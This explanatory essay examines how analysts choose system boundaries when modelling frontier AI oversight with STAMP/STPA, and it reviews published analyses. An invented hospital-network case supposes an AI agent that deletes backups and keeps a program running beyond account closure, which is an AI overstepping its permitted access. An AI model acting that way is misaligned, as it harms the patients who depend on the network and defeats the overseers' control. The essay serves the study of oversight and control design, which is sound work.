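# Choosing system boundaries when modeling frontier AI oversight as a control structure

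## What a control structure is and what its boundary decides

A control structure is a model of a system that shows who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back. Safety engineers have drawn such models for aircraft and public water supplies, and researchers have recently begun to draw them for frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. One box in the diagram might represent the company that trains an AI model, another an agency that oversees the company, and another the firms that buy access. The analyst also draws a system boundary, which separates the actors inside the system from its environment, meaning everything outside that can still affect what happens inside. For frontier AI, where to draw that boundary is far from obvious.

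### Safety as a control problem

These models are based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Older accident models describe a chain of failures in which one part breaks the next until somebody gets hurt. On that view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that this approach worked well enough for simple electromechanical machines but misses many accidents in systems with a lot of software and people.

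The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, shows how a system can fail even when its components work as specified. As the lander's legs unfolded during descent, sensors in them picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal. The onboard computer mistook the signal for touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 meters above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of workshop slides, puts the impact at 50 miles per hour and points out that every component did exactly what its designers had specified. The lander was lost because nothing in the design enforced the condition that it must not hit the ground harder than it could bear.

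In STAMP, such a condition is called a safety constraint, and it is the basic unit of analysis. Accidents happen when the controls that should enforce a constraint are missing or inadequate. Leveson defines controls broadly, to include mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, government rules, insurance policies and workers' self-interest. This breadth lets analysts apply the method to companies and public agencies as well as machines. It also makes the boundary harder to choose, because almost anyone near a system has some kind of control.

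Leveson and Thomas (2018), the standard handbook for applying the theory, uses air traffic to explain a single control loop. If airlines flew whenever and wherever they liked, they might all try to land at Chicago, New York or Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving, although this sometimes means that a flight can't take its best route. Air traffic control is the controller, a term that covers organizations and software as well as people. Its control actions are the instructions and clearances it gives to pilots. The controlled process is the traffic, meaning the crews and the aircraft they fly. Feedback is the information the controller receives about that process, such as radar positions, pilots' replies or a declared emergency. The controller uses feedback to build a process model, which is its understanding of where each aircraft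 is and what it is doing. If the process model is wrong, even a competent controller can give a dangerous order. For example, a controller who believes an aircraft is descending when it is climbing may clear another aircraft into its path.

Loops like this one form a hierarchy. The flight crew takes instructions from air traffic control and commands the aircraft's automation, which moves the physical parts. A higher position on the diagram represents greater authority. Leveson and Thomas warn that a downward arrow means only that a channel for commands exists, and pilots may still refuse an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it. They also warn that provoking a response is not the same as having control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react but has no authority over it. Both warnings matter when analyzing the AI industry, where companies influence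 one another much more than they command one another.

Thomas adds four conditions for control, taken from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out what state the system is in, and a model of how it behaves. An overseer who can order a shutdown but never learns that one is needed has a goal and a way to affect the system, but does not control it.

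### The four steps of the analysis

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that turns this theory into a procedure for finding dangers in advance.

Its first step defines the purpose of the analysis. The people with a stake in the system name the losses they will not accept, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft or a leak of sensitive information. The analyst fixes the boundary and then lists the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. In air traffic, one hazard is that aircraft violate the minimum separation. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint, that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and naming no individual component in them. "Brake failure" therefore does not belong on the list, because it is a possible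 cause of a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" does not belong there either, because an airline cannot operate without it.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, coarsely at first, and assigns each controller responsibilities based on the safety constraints. The responsibilities determine what control actions the controller needs, and the decisions behind those actions determine what feedback it needs. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that can act but lacks the information to decide how.

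The third step takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. The answers are unsafe control actions, and they come in four kinds, which air traffic can illustrate:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires, as when two aircraft converge and nobody tells either to turn.
- The controller gives a command that creates the hazard, as when it clears one aircraft to climb through another's altitude.
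- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or stays in force too long, as when an aircraft remains on an assigned heading until it nears high ground.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. The handbook's main worked example is an automatic brake on an airliner, which must brake on landing and must not brake during a normal takeoff.

The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or why a good command would have no effect. The automatic brake might do nothing on landing because the wheels are skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly to signal a touchdown, so it still registers the aircraft as airborne. Or the brake might work correctly and the aircraft might slide on the wet runway anyway. In both scenarios, rain is outside the system and enters the analysis as a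 disturbance, which the system has to withstand but does not control.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison with older techniques it found all the causes the others found and many more, but they give no figures with this claim. They also call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. Even if they are right, the proof covers only the ways a given command can go wrong, so it doesn't help identify commands that belong to someone the analyst left out of the diagram.

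### Why the boundary comes before the hazards

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system being analyzed. Pilots may call a storm a hazard, but in STPA the hazard is that the storm harms the aircraft, which designers can address by routing flights around storms or building a stronger aircraft. Because analysts can't write down a hazard until they have decided what the system is, the handbook has them set the boundary in the first step, before they write any hazards or draw any controllers.

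Leveson and Thomas make the point with a nuclear power plant. Suppose people die after an accident there. Three things may have contributed: the plant released radioactive material, a city stood nearby, and the wind was blowing toward it. The engineers cannot control the wind, and they may have had no say in where the city is. They can control the release. So the hazard reads "the plant releases dangerous materials", and the wind and the city belong to the environment. Leveson writes the relation almost as a sum:

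hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

The analyst then assumes the worst about conditions outside the system. A plant that leaks is therefore treated as hazardous even if the wind usually blows the leak out to sea.

A model can still account for something placed in the environment, but no one in the model can change it. Leveson illustrates this with a chemical plant. If the boundary encloses only the plant, the designers' job is to prevent an uncontrolled release. If it also encloses the local authorities, other measures become available, such as zoning rules that keep houses away from the fence, evacuation plans, and medical treatment for people who have breathed the fumes. She notes that towns tend to grow toward such plants over the years, because people want to live near their jobs or because the land is cheap. The plant's designer would treat this growth as a worsening environment,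 while a planning office inside the boundary would treat it as a process to control.

She also gives the smaller example of an automatic door, whose hazards depend on the system it is part of. Considered alone, the door has one obvious hazard, which is closing on somebody. In a building, it could also trap people during a fire. On a train, it must stay closed between stations except in an emergency, when it must open.

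Leveson calls the choice of boundary arbitrary and says that the most useful boundary includes whatever the designer has some control over. That test is hard to apply when nobody designs the whole system. An arbitrary first choice may do little damage if later steps can correct it, and STPA allows some correction because it is iterative. For example, if an analyst finds an unsafe control action that matches no hazard on the list, a hazard is missing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI, says that the hazards depend on the context of the control structure and on details of the design, so some iteration is normal.

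The analysis identifies unsafe control actions only for controllers in the drawing. If the analyst mislabels a command as feedback, the next step will usually find the same scenario by another route, as Leveson and Thomas explain. If the analyst leaves out a whole company, however, there is no table of that company's commands to examine. The omission may still show up in the fourth step as a recurring disturbance, but only if somebody asks where the disturbance originates.

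### One AI hazard under two boundaries

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI and gives a sample safety constraint: safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. The corresponding hazard is a deployed model that can do more than its safeguards can contain. The constraint does not specify whose safeguards these are, which depends on where the system boundary is drawn.

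Take an invented case. A developer sells access to a model that can operate computers on its own. A contractor that runs computer networks for hospitals builds a maintenance agent on the model and gives it administrator passwords. The loss to prevent is the failure of a hospital network. With the boundary around the developer alone, the hazard might read:

> *Developer only*: The developer supplies a model whose capabilities exceed the safeguards that the developer has placed on it.

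The contractor is now part of the environment, so the analyst must assume the worst plausible one, who gives the model every password and reads no logs. The developer can test the model more thoroughly before selling it, train it to refuse destructive commands, monitor traffic for signs of trouble and cut off access. It can also put conditions in the contract, but the analyst cannot rely on them because such a contractor would ignore them.

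> *Developer and customers*: A model operates in a customer's product with more autonomy than the safeguards of developer and customer together can contain.

The contractor has become a controller, and handing over a password is one of its control actions. The analyst can now apply the questions of the third step to the contractor, such as whether it grants administrator rights when nobody is supervising the agent, or withdraws them too late after the agent has misbehaved. The answers can suggest new remedies, such as narrower permissions or having a person approve each change to a live network. The analyst can also examine the feedback between the two companies. Perhaps the developer's tests showed that the model sometimes deletes backups, but the contractor never heard about it. Perhaps each company assumed the other was supervising the agent. As with the Mars lander, both parties may have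 done everything they had promised. In the narrower model, the same gap would look like another case of customer carelessness.

The wider boundary looks better here, and Leveson gives a general reason to expect this. Engineers who try to control a launch hazard through spacecraft design alone may have to sacrifice more than if they also used launch procedures and ground equipment. Similarly, a developer that must plan for the worst customer may have to severely restrict the model for all the others. But the narrower boundary has the advantage of placing no constraints on people the developer may be unable to direct. A constraint on the hospital contractor is useful only if somebody can enforce it, and including a company within the boundary doesn't give anyone the power to do so.

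### Actors whose place is in dispute

Customers are only one of the groups that an analyst of frontier AI could reasonably place inside or outside the system boundary. Chipmakers sell the processors on which developers train their models, and the analyst may treat them as suppliers of a part or as controllers who decide who gets it. Compute providers, which rent out data centers, can cut a customer off but may know little about what the customer is running. Downstream deployers, like the hospital contractor, decide what a model may access, though they didn't make it. Fine-tuners retrain an existing model and can remove its safeguards, and once a developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies. Foreign developers can create the same dangers from beyond the reach of the authorities included in the control structure. Users who misuse a system are in some respects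 an outside hazard, like bad weather, but a developer can refuse their requests or close their accounts. Outside defenders, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, may be able to prevent a loss even after an AI system has given dangerous help.

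## The test of control, and why it is hard to apply when nobody designs the whole system

In *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, a set of workshop slides proposing STAMP for AI regulation, Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024) ask whether the system under analysis should be the state, the organization, the user or the large language model, and they leave the choice open. STPA's test for choosing is what the designers can control. Leveson and Thomas write that the boundary should include the parts "over which the system designers have some control".

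The rule suits an aircraft, which has a design team. Oversight of frontier AI grew out of company policies, contracts and statutes that different people wrote for different reasons. An analyst therefore has to decide who the "designers" are before applying the rule.

### Leveson's reasons for the rule

Leveson defends the rule on practical grounds. Engineers can eliminate or control a hazard only if it is something they can change. Once the analyst has drawn the boundary, the designers are responsible only for the factors they can control, including any that the designers of a larger system have given them as requirements.

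Her aviation example shows how this divides up a single accident. The designer of an onboard collision-avoidance system can affect how far apart two aircraft stay, so for that designer the hazard is a loss of minimum separation. Whether two aircraft that come too close then collide also depends on visibility, weather and how alert the pilots are, which the designer can't control and so treats as environment. Other people control some of these factors. Air traffic controllers steer aircraft away from storms, and other parts of the air transport system select and train pilots.

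Leveson explains this by saying that any system can be part of a larger one, which has control over larger hazards. She therefore wants engineers to study the whole before they design the components. She also warns that when existing systems are combined, each may have been safe in its original setting, but the constraints built into it may not control the hazards of the combination. An AI agent installed in a hospital network is one such combination.

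The boundary does not end anyone's duties, either. In her chemical plant example, designers whose boundary stops at the fence must still give the local authorities the information they need to plan for an emergency. Two parties may also share responsibility for one hazard. The plant's designers and a government agency may both be concerned with preventing a toxic release, although the agency's role may be limited to approvals and inspections.

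All this assumes that somebody designs each piece. Leveson accepts that the control structures of social systems often evolve instead, but she argues that analysts can still examine and "reengineer" them. Her example is drug safety in the United States, where the losses are patients taking a drug that harms them or never getting a treatment they need. She thinks most people in the industry mean well and do their best under the incentives they face, but that the interests of the separate groups don't add up to the interest of society.

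Her model of drug safety includes Congress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), academic advisers, research scientists, scientific journals, insurers, manufacturers, physicians and patients. No designer controls all of them. Congress can instruct the FDA, but nobody in the model commands the journals. The actors share a responsibility for safety, such as publishing accurate results or reporting side effects. Shared responsibility is a broader test than the one in her discussion of boundaries.

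### Whose control counts, and how much is "some"

In the invented case of the hospital contractor, which builds a maintenance agent on a developer's model, at least three parties could be considered the designer. The developer designs the model, the contractor designs the agent, and a legislature could redesign the rules for both. If the legislature's control counts, nearly everything within a country's borders is inside the system, because a legislature can pass a law about nearly anything. If only the developer's control counts, the law is part of the environment, because the developer doesn't control it.

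The rule doesn't settle how much control puts something inside the system. Immediately after stating it, Leveson and Thomas explain that losses may involve aspects of the environment over which the "designer or operator has only partial control". This explanation adds operators to the designers named in the rule, and it allows something under partial control to be outside the system. It is hard to see how partial control differs from the rule's standard of some control. The developer can close the contractor's account but cannot make it read its logs, so the rule seems to put the contractor inside the system, while the explanation allows it to stay outside. This ambiguity matters little to an aircraft manufacturer, but it affects most of the relationships between companies in AI.

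How much control a designer has also depends on what the designer chooses to build. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what industrial disasters can teach AI developers, describes how early factory owners and machine designers blamed injuries on workers who misused the machines. The designers could have influenced that behavior all along, and they eventually adopted the principle that if safety depended on a worker doing something, the machine should be built so that the job could not go on until the worker had done it.

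A developer may be in the same position when it says it cannot control what customers do with passwords. It could, for instance, refuse to run an agent with administrator rights until a second person has approved those rights. A company that applies the test of control to itself has an incentive to find that it controls very little.

Kroll and colleagues describe a scope that avoids this incentive. They say a systems approach to safety takes in as much of a system's development, operation and management as it needs to assess the paths to the defined losses. A company can't escape the analysis by disclaiming control. However, the paths to a loss have no natural end. The hospital's electricity supplier is on one of them, and so is the school that trained its network engineers. Relevance to the loss is a good guide to what an analyst should examine, but the analyst still needs some test of control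 to identify who could carry out a safety constraint.

Some powers exist in law, but nobody has used them. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. If the Commission never uses these powers, does it control the release of models?

STPA gives a good reason to include a controller that has never used its power, since an arrow in the control structure represents a channel whether or not anyone has used it. If the analyst leaves out the Commission because it has never recalled anything, the analyst cannot identify cases where the Commission should order a recall but doesn't.

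In the drug safety case, Leveson lists the responsibilities that each actor is supposed to have and warns that the actors may not be living up to them. She writes that the structure looks strong as designed but has not always worked. An unused power may lack staff or a working procedure, and a court may read it narrowly, so the analyst should include it and mark it as untried.

### Three analysts and three boundaries

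Now suppose the developer is American and the contractor runs the networks of a nonprofit hospital in Ohio and a hospital in Germany. Three analysts apply the same rule, each for a different organization.

The developer's analyst includes the model, the developer's staff, its monitoring and its decisions about who gets an account. The contractor is inside the boundary only as an account holder. The two hospitals are the contractor's customers, and the developer may not know their names. Regulators are part of the environment because the developer cannot direct them.

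An analyst at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, starts from the agency's power over unfair and deceptive business practices. The analyst's system therefore includes the developer's claims to buyers about its safeguards, as well as careless security at the contractor. Much of the developer's internal testing is outside the system unless it bears on a claim or an injury, because the FTC does not license models before release. The Ohio hospital is also mostly outside, because the FTC's authority generally doesn't extend to nonprofits.

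The EU's analyst works at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The American developer is inside the analyst's system boundary because it sells its model in the EU. National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most companies that build products on another company's model, so the contractor's work in Germany is at best on the boundary. The AI Office has no authority over the contractor's work in Ohio.

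All three analysts have applied the rule correctly, yet only the developer is clearly inside all three of their models. The Ohio hospital, where the patients are, is outside or nearly outside every one. A fourth analyst, at the US Department of Health and Human Services, would include the hospital because the department enforces security rules for patient records, but would have little authority over the AI model.

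### Grading control by authority, feedback and speed

A yes-or-no test hides these differences. STPA has no scale for degrees of control, but an analyst can build one from Ashby's four conditions for control, which Leveson also uses. The scale below is an interpretation of her theory. It covers an actor's authority to change the process, the feedback the actor receives about the process, and whether the actor can respond in time. It leaves out two of Ashby's conditions, a goal and a process model, because the analyst supplies the goal when assigning a responsibility, and the model's accuracy depends largely on the feedback.

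Authority ranges from a legal order with penalties, to the right to end a contract, to a polite request. Feedback ranges from live monitoring to reading about an accident in the news. An actor may be strong in one and weak in the other.

Leveson's drug safety case shows why it helps to ask separately who has feedback and who has authority. The FDA's Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology studies reports of harm from drugs already on sale. It can recommend that a dangerous drug leave the market, but only the Office of New Drugs can require this. Because feedback and authority are in different offices, the FDA controls the hazard only if the recommendation reaches the Office of New Drugs and that office acts on it. An analyst who writes only that "the FDA has control" will not check whether this happens.

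Speed matters because every control loop has delays. Leveson distinguishes delays in measuring the process, delays in carrying out a command, and delays in the process's own response. When protection depends on somebody detecting a problem, working out what it means and responding, she writes, all of this must finish before the loss occurs. That gives a timing condition:

feedback delay + decision time + time to take effect < time to harm

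Suppose the hospital contractor's agent begins deleting backups and the network will fail six hours later. The developer's monitoring flags the traffic after one hour. An engineer takes two hours to decide that this isn't ordinary maintenance, and closing the account takes fifteen minutes. The total is 3.25 hours, so the developer can prevent the loss. A government agency learns of the incident after three days, takes fourteen days to decide, and needs one more day for its order to take effect. Its total is eighteen days, or 432 hours.

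The developer's margin could disappear on a holiday weekend, when the decision might take nine hours. The total would then be 10.25 hours, and the network would fail first. An analyst using STPA looks for commands that come too late, so the analyst should use the slow figure and not the average. The analyst should also check what "take effect" means, because closing the account won't stop a program that the agent has already left running on the hospital's own machines.

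The agency can still have a place in the model. Leveson contrasts controls that have to respond with passive ones, such as a fence or a containment vessel, which protect people by being there. A rule that hospitals must keep a copy of their backups offline works much like a passive control, because the agency can make it a year in advance and doesn't have to act faster than the agent. The agency does have to update the rule before the technology outgrows it, and agencies can be late in doing so. Leveson notes that standards may take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current practice. She says the common remedy is to delegate responsibility to lower levels that get information sooner. In this case, the agency could require the developer to keep someone on duty at all hours with the power to close accounts.

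The same agency can therefore be a controller for backup rules but have no useful control over an attack in progress. An analyst can place it inside the boundary for the first purpose without relying on it for the second.

Actors with neither authority nor feedback can stay in the environment, provided the analyst records what the model assumes about them, known as interface assumptions. These assumptions go out of date. Leveson gives the example of heart pacemakers, whose designers assumed the patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later began using the devices in children, and the old safety analysis no longer held.

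### Oversight without a single top

In Leveson's general diagram of a regulated American industry, legislatures stand above agencies, agencies above companies, and managers above the people who do the work. Oversight of AI has no single authority at the top. Rival states do not take orders from one another, agencies within one country may have overlapping powers over the same product, and companies try to influence the officials who regulate them.

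Political scientists call such an arrangement polycentric governance, meaning oversight by several decision-making bodies, none of which commands all the others. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren developed the idea in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), when many reformers wanted to merge the overlapping local authorities of American cities. In the early 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her students tested the reformers' assumptions by comparing neighborhoods served by the large Indianapolis city police force with similar neighborhoods nearby that had their own small departments. People served by the small departments generally reported better service. But some police work, such as running a crime laboratory, benefits from a larger scale, so she did not conclude that small departments are always better.

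According to the 1961 paper, independent authorities form a system only to the extent that they take one another into account, whether by competing, making agreements or using a central mechanism to settle conflicts. AI oversight meets this condition better within a country than between rival countries. Two US agencies that disagree about a developer can turn to the same courts or to Congress. The US and Chinese governments watch each other closely and can negotiate, but neither has to accept a ruling from a higher authority.

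Companies' influence over their regulators is also hard to classify. In Leveson's general diagram, lobbying is one of the upward channels to the legislature, along with government reports, hearings and accidents, so it counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, but they also tie it to authority. Lobbying is purposeful and has a goal but lacks authority, so by their account it is not control.

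A developer can persuade a legislature to drop a testing requirement without telling it anything false about AI. The developer has then changed the constraint that the legislature is willing to enforce. An analyst who checks only whether feedback is missing, late or inaccurate will miss this change, so the analyst also has to ask who can change a controller's goals.

A defender of STAMP can answer that the theory never required a single chain of command. Leveson and Thomas allow several controllers at the same level, with no authority over one another, to act on the same process. They even see advantages in this, since nobody has to wait for a superior's permission if several operators can each abort a dangerous operation. The risk is that each operator assumes another will act.

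Leveson also discusses conflicts between controllers, drawing on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers act on the same process or on neighboring ones. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Leplat also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups were working together, although such areas made up only a small part of the total.

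This evidence and Ostrom's measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ostrom studied everyday service, which residents can judge and complain about, while the steel figure counts damage. Overlapping authorities might well provide better service on most days and still be dangerous when they need to act together quickly.

The best-known example of conflicting control in Leveson's book is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over southern Germany. The onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, and one crew obeyed the system while the other obeyed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source, whichever it was. Leveson's remedy is to resolve such conflicts at a higher level, for instance with a rule about which instruction pilots should follow.

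STPA can find similar conflicts in AI oversight. For example, a US agency might order a developer to keep some test results secret for security reasons while the European Commission demands to see them. An analyst would notice the contradiction as soon as both commands appeared in the control structure. The natural safety constraint would require the two authorities to agree on whose order prevails. But no authority above both of them can impose this constraint, and STPA cannot create one.

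Aviation suggests a partial solution. After the 2002 collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, made clear that pilots should follow the onboard system. The agency does not command its member states, which can notify it when their practices differ from its standards. Agreement was possible partly because no government wants aircraft to collide. Leveson writes that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. Rival governments may not agree on such a set for AI. If each regards the other's lead as a loss, no joint list of losses can satisfy both.

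### Ulrich's case for arguing about boundaries openly

Leveson gives stakeholders a say in which losses and hazards matter but ties the boundary to what the designer controls. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss theorist of social planning, would not accept this division of labor. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), he argued that boundary judgments embody values because they determine which facts are relevant and whose interests count. On his view, experts who leave a group of people out of a model have chosen to treat those people as irrelevant, and they owe the people affected a defense of that choice.

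Ulrich proposed twelve questions that make such choices explicit. They cover whose interests a plan serves, who has power over it, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. Planners answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be.

Some of Ulrich's questions about power are close to the test of control, such as which conditions of success the decision maker controls and which belong to the environment. But Ulrich also asks which conditions *ought* to be outside the decision maker's control. Suppose that a developer chooses, pays and instructs the people who evaluate its models. By the test of control, these evaluators are inside the developer's system, but the test can't show whether the developer should have that control. Ulrich's question addresses this, and it matters because evaluators who depend on the developer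 are poorly placed to hold it to account.

His approach also changes who can object. In the developer's model, patients in the Ohio hospital are only possible losses, whereas Ulrich would have somebody speak for them before the boundary is settled. That person could ask why the developer treats the contractor's handling of passwords as beyond its control when it could insist on a second approval. Asking this requires no expertise in machine learning. Ulrich thought that ordinary citizens could challenge experts in this way, by pointing to assumptions that expertise cannot justify.

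Open argument also has weaknesses. It doesn't identify any unsafe control actions. Companies with lawyers and spare time may dominate the discussion or refuse to take part. Somebody also has to find out how long an agency takes to hear about an incident, because discussion can't settle that.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the graded test also depends on value judgments. If the analyst counts the network's failure as the harm, the developer in the hospital example has six hours to respond. If the analyst counts the first surgery the hospital has to postpone, the developer may have only one hour, and its response comes too late. The analyst cannot choose between these deadlines using facts about monitoring and staffing, and the patients have at least as good a claim as the developer to be heard on the choice.

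## How published analyses drew the line and what they could find

Researchers have applied STPA to AI with boundaries as narrow as one control loop and as wide as the world economy. Their studies show what kinds of problems an analyst can find with each boundary. They don't isolate the effect of the boundary, because they also differ in the AI systems examined, the evidence available and the level of detail.

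### A boundary around one company

Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, draw the boundary around a single frontier developer, a generic company they pieced together from legislation and from real companies' safety frameworks and risk reports. Its engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. The fullest version of the model has 15 controllers, all inside the company: five AI monitors and reviewers, four security mechanisms such as access controls, and six human roles, from code reviewer to executive safety officer.

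Alongside STPA, the authors used a related method called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for gaps in a written plan for a system. They set out the plan as a table with 21 rows. Each row gives a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Checking the rows produced about 50 items concerning completeness and consistency, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. In four rows, the public documents name nobody to carry out the control action:

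- maintaining the policy on which sensitive company resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of the model and writing the quarterly summaries required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI
- pausing or restricting the model, or giving its work to a weaker but more trusted one, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

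Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that companies leave these jobs undone, since a company may have assigned them without telling the public. Finding out whether it has would take better evidence, not a different boundary. They also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. Their table makes this less certain, because it lists the executive safety officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

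The narrow boundary makes such gaps easy to act on because every controller belongs to the same company. Management can close a gap by giving somebody the job, and an outsider can ask the company a precise question, such as who has the authority to pause the model.

The regulator is outside the boundary and appears only as the recipient of reports. An analyst can use this model to examine whether the company reports an incident within the 15 days that SB 53 allows, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, but not whether anyone at the regulator reads the report or acts on it.

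### Whose losses count

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses from the point of view of the developer and its executives: intellectual property, adherence to the company's own ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure and code. The study concentrates on intellectual property and human control. The list does not include deaths outside the company, even though their definition of loss of control includes serious harm to society.

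The paper acknowledges that this appears to understate the stakes. It treats society as a higher-level stakeholder, affected by what the company's system produces. If somebody steals a model, for example, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the model's uncontrolled spread. The paper argues that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

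This is a reasonable way to keep a first study manageable, but STPA does not require losses to fall inside the boundary. In Leveson and Thomas's nuclear plant example, the analysis aims to prevent deaths in a city outside the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues could have kept the company as their system and added deaths outside it to their list of losses.

Suppose thieves copy a model and use it to attack hospitals. On the company's list of losses, the loss of intellectual property is complete once the thieves have the copy. The company has good reason to prevent the theft and, where the law requires it, to report it. But no loss on the list gives it a direct reason to warn the hospitals. Adding deaths to the list would give it one without moving the system boundary.

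Other hazards would still be missing, such as a regulator having too few staff to read incident reports or a hospital contractor giving an agent more permissions than it needs. These conditions are outside the company, so an analyst would have to widen the boundary to treat them as hazards. Carlucci and colleagues therefore missed some hazards because of whose losses they counted and others because of where they drew the boundary.

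The two choices are connected because the paper applies the test of control to the stakeholders. It took the developer and its executives as the stakeholders, so a boundary around the company followed naturally.

### From development teams to the civil court

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three smaller systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. They drew three boundaries for each system, around processes such as collecting data, building the model and using it. They drew none around the model alone, because developers control the data and the design but have much less control over what a model learns.

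They also found that a boundary could be too broad to be useful. For the image generators, "use of the demo" covered so many activities that they couldn't tell whether anyone in the system could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to making and sharing a particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people could control the spread of false or harmful images through their prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

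Rismani and colleagues drew boundaries around working processes, which helped them find communication failures between teams. For example, model developers often use a dataset that another group put together earlier and have no channel for telling that group about problems. The researchers also noticed that a hospital could reverse the roles of physician and software by requiring physicians to follow the sepsis alert, so that the alert in effect controls them.

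The study's boundaries "did not explicitly focus" on governance mechanisms inside or outside companies, but some appeared anyway. In the image generator case, an analyst responsible for AI safety gives requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. The study could therefore find that this analyst may not have time to review the data before launch. Asking whether a regulator should delay the launch would require a boundary that includes the regulator.

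*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines the governance of Avola, a program that applies the rules of welfare law and helps caseworkers in one Dutch municipality decide who qualifies for benefits. The municipality describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people from the municipality's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organizations took part. Six of them annotated maps of the system, and the researchers merged these maps and used them for an STPA.

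The sepsis alert and Avola share the hazard that a professional trusts a wrong output. Rismani and colleagues trace this mistake back to possible causes, such as missing data, a badly trained model or a physician who misunderstands the alert. De Troya and colleagues also trace its consequences. In their hypothetical case, a caseworker accepts a recommendation based on outdated records and wrongly refuses someone benefits. The person complains, but the municipality may handle complaints one at a time, so nobody notices a pattern and the contractor that built Avola never corrects the error. An ombudsman who asks how the program implements the law receives a document that mentions "legal tests" without describing them. A case in civil court then fails for lack of evidence.

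Following the mistake this far revealed another loss, that a citizen cannot contest a wrong decision. An analysis that stopped at the caseworker would have no reason to list that loss, because the complaints office, the ombudsman and the court would be outside its boundary.

The researchers did not show that these events had happened, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the municipality's impact assessment. However, the assessment gave no error rate for Avola and described errors as too marginal to quantify. Because the researchers were mainly interested in the register, they did not interview Avola's developers and couldn't say whether the contractor tested the program more rigorously than the assessment suggested. Avola also follows written rules and is far simpler than a frontier model. The study is better evidence for including complaint channels and courts in a model than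 for how to oversee a frontier developer.

### The world economy and a single loop

*STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* places nearly everyone inside the boundary, with 14 kinds of controller that include governments, investors, AI laboratories, compute providers and labor ministries. It derives 65 unsafe control actions and nine loss scenarios from these controllers' 26 control actions. The paper is self-published and shows no sign of outside review, so it is useful mainly as an example of a very wide model.

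In one scenario, antitrust authorities look mainly at mergers and the conduct of dominant firms, but a few companies could gain control of computing power through long, exclusive contracts that don't trigger a merger review. An analyst working inside one developer would be unlikely to list this hazard, because the developer may be the customer that benefits from the contract. In another scenario, a controller is missing because no institution is responsible for making sure that productivity gains from AI reach workers and the public.

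This broad model loses detail by treating the world's AI laboratories, perhaps a dozen of them, as one kind of controller. Carlucci and colleagues found 15 controllers inside a single developer, and they needed that level of detail to notice that the public documents name nobody to pause the AI model.

A wide model also depends on many more facts, and one in this analysis is wrong or out of date. According to the analysis, no outside party has standing to enforce a laboratory's safety framework, but in California, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The analysis also includes an assurance that the system will respond as predicted if governments adopt one of its remedies. STPA cannot support that assurance, because it does not forecast how people will react to a new rule.

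Even this model has an environment. Its text concedes that it may miss failures that depend on actors it left there.

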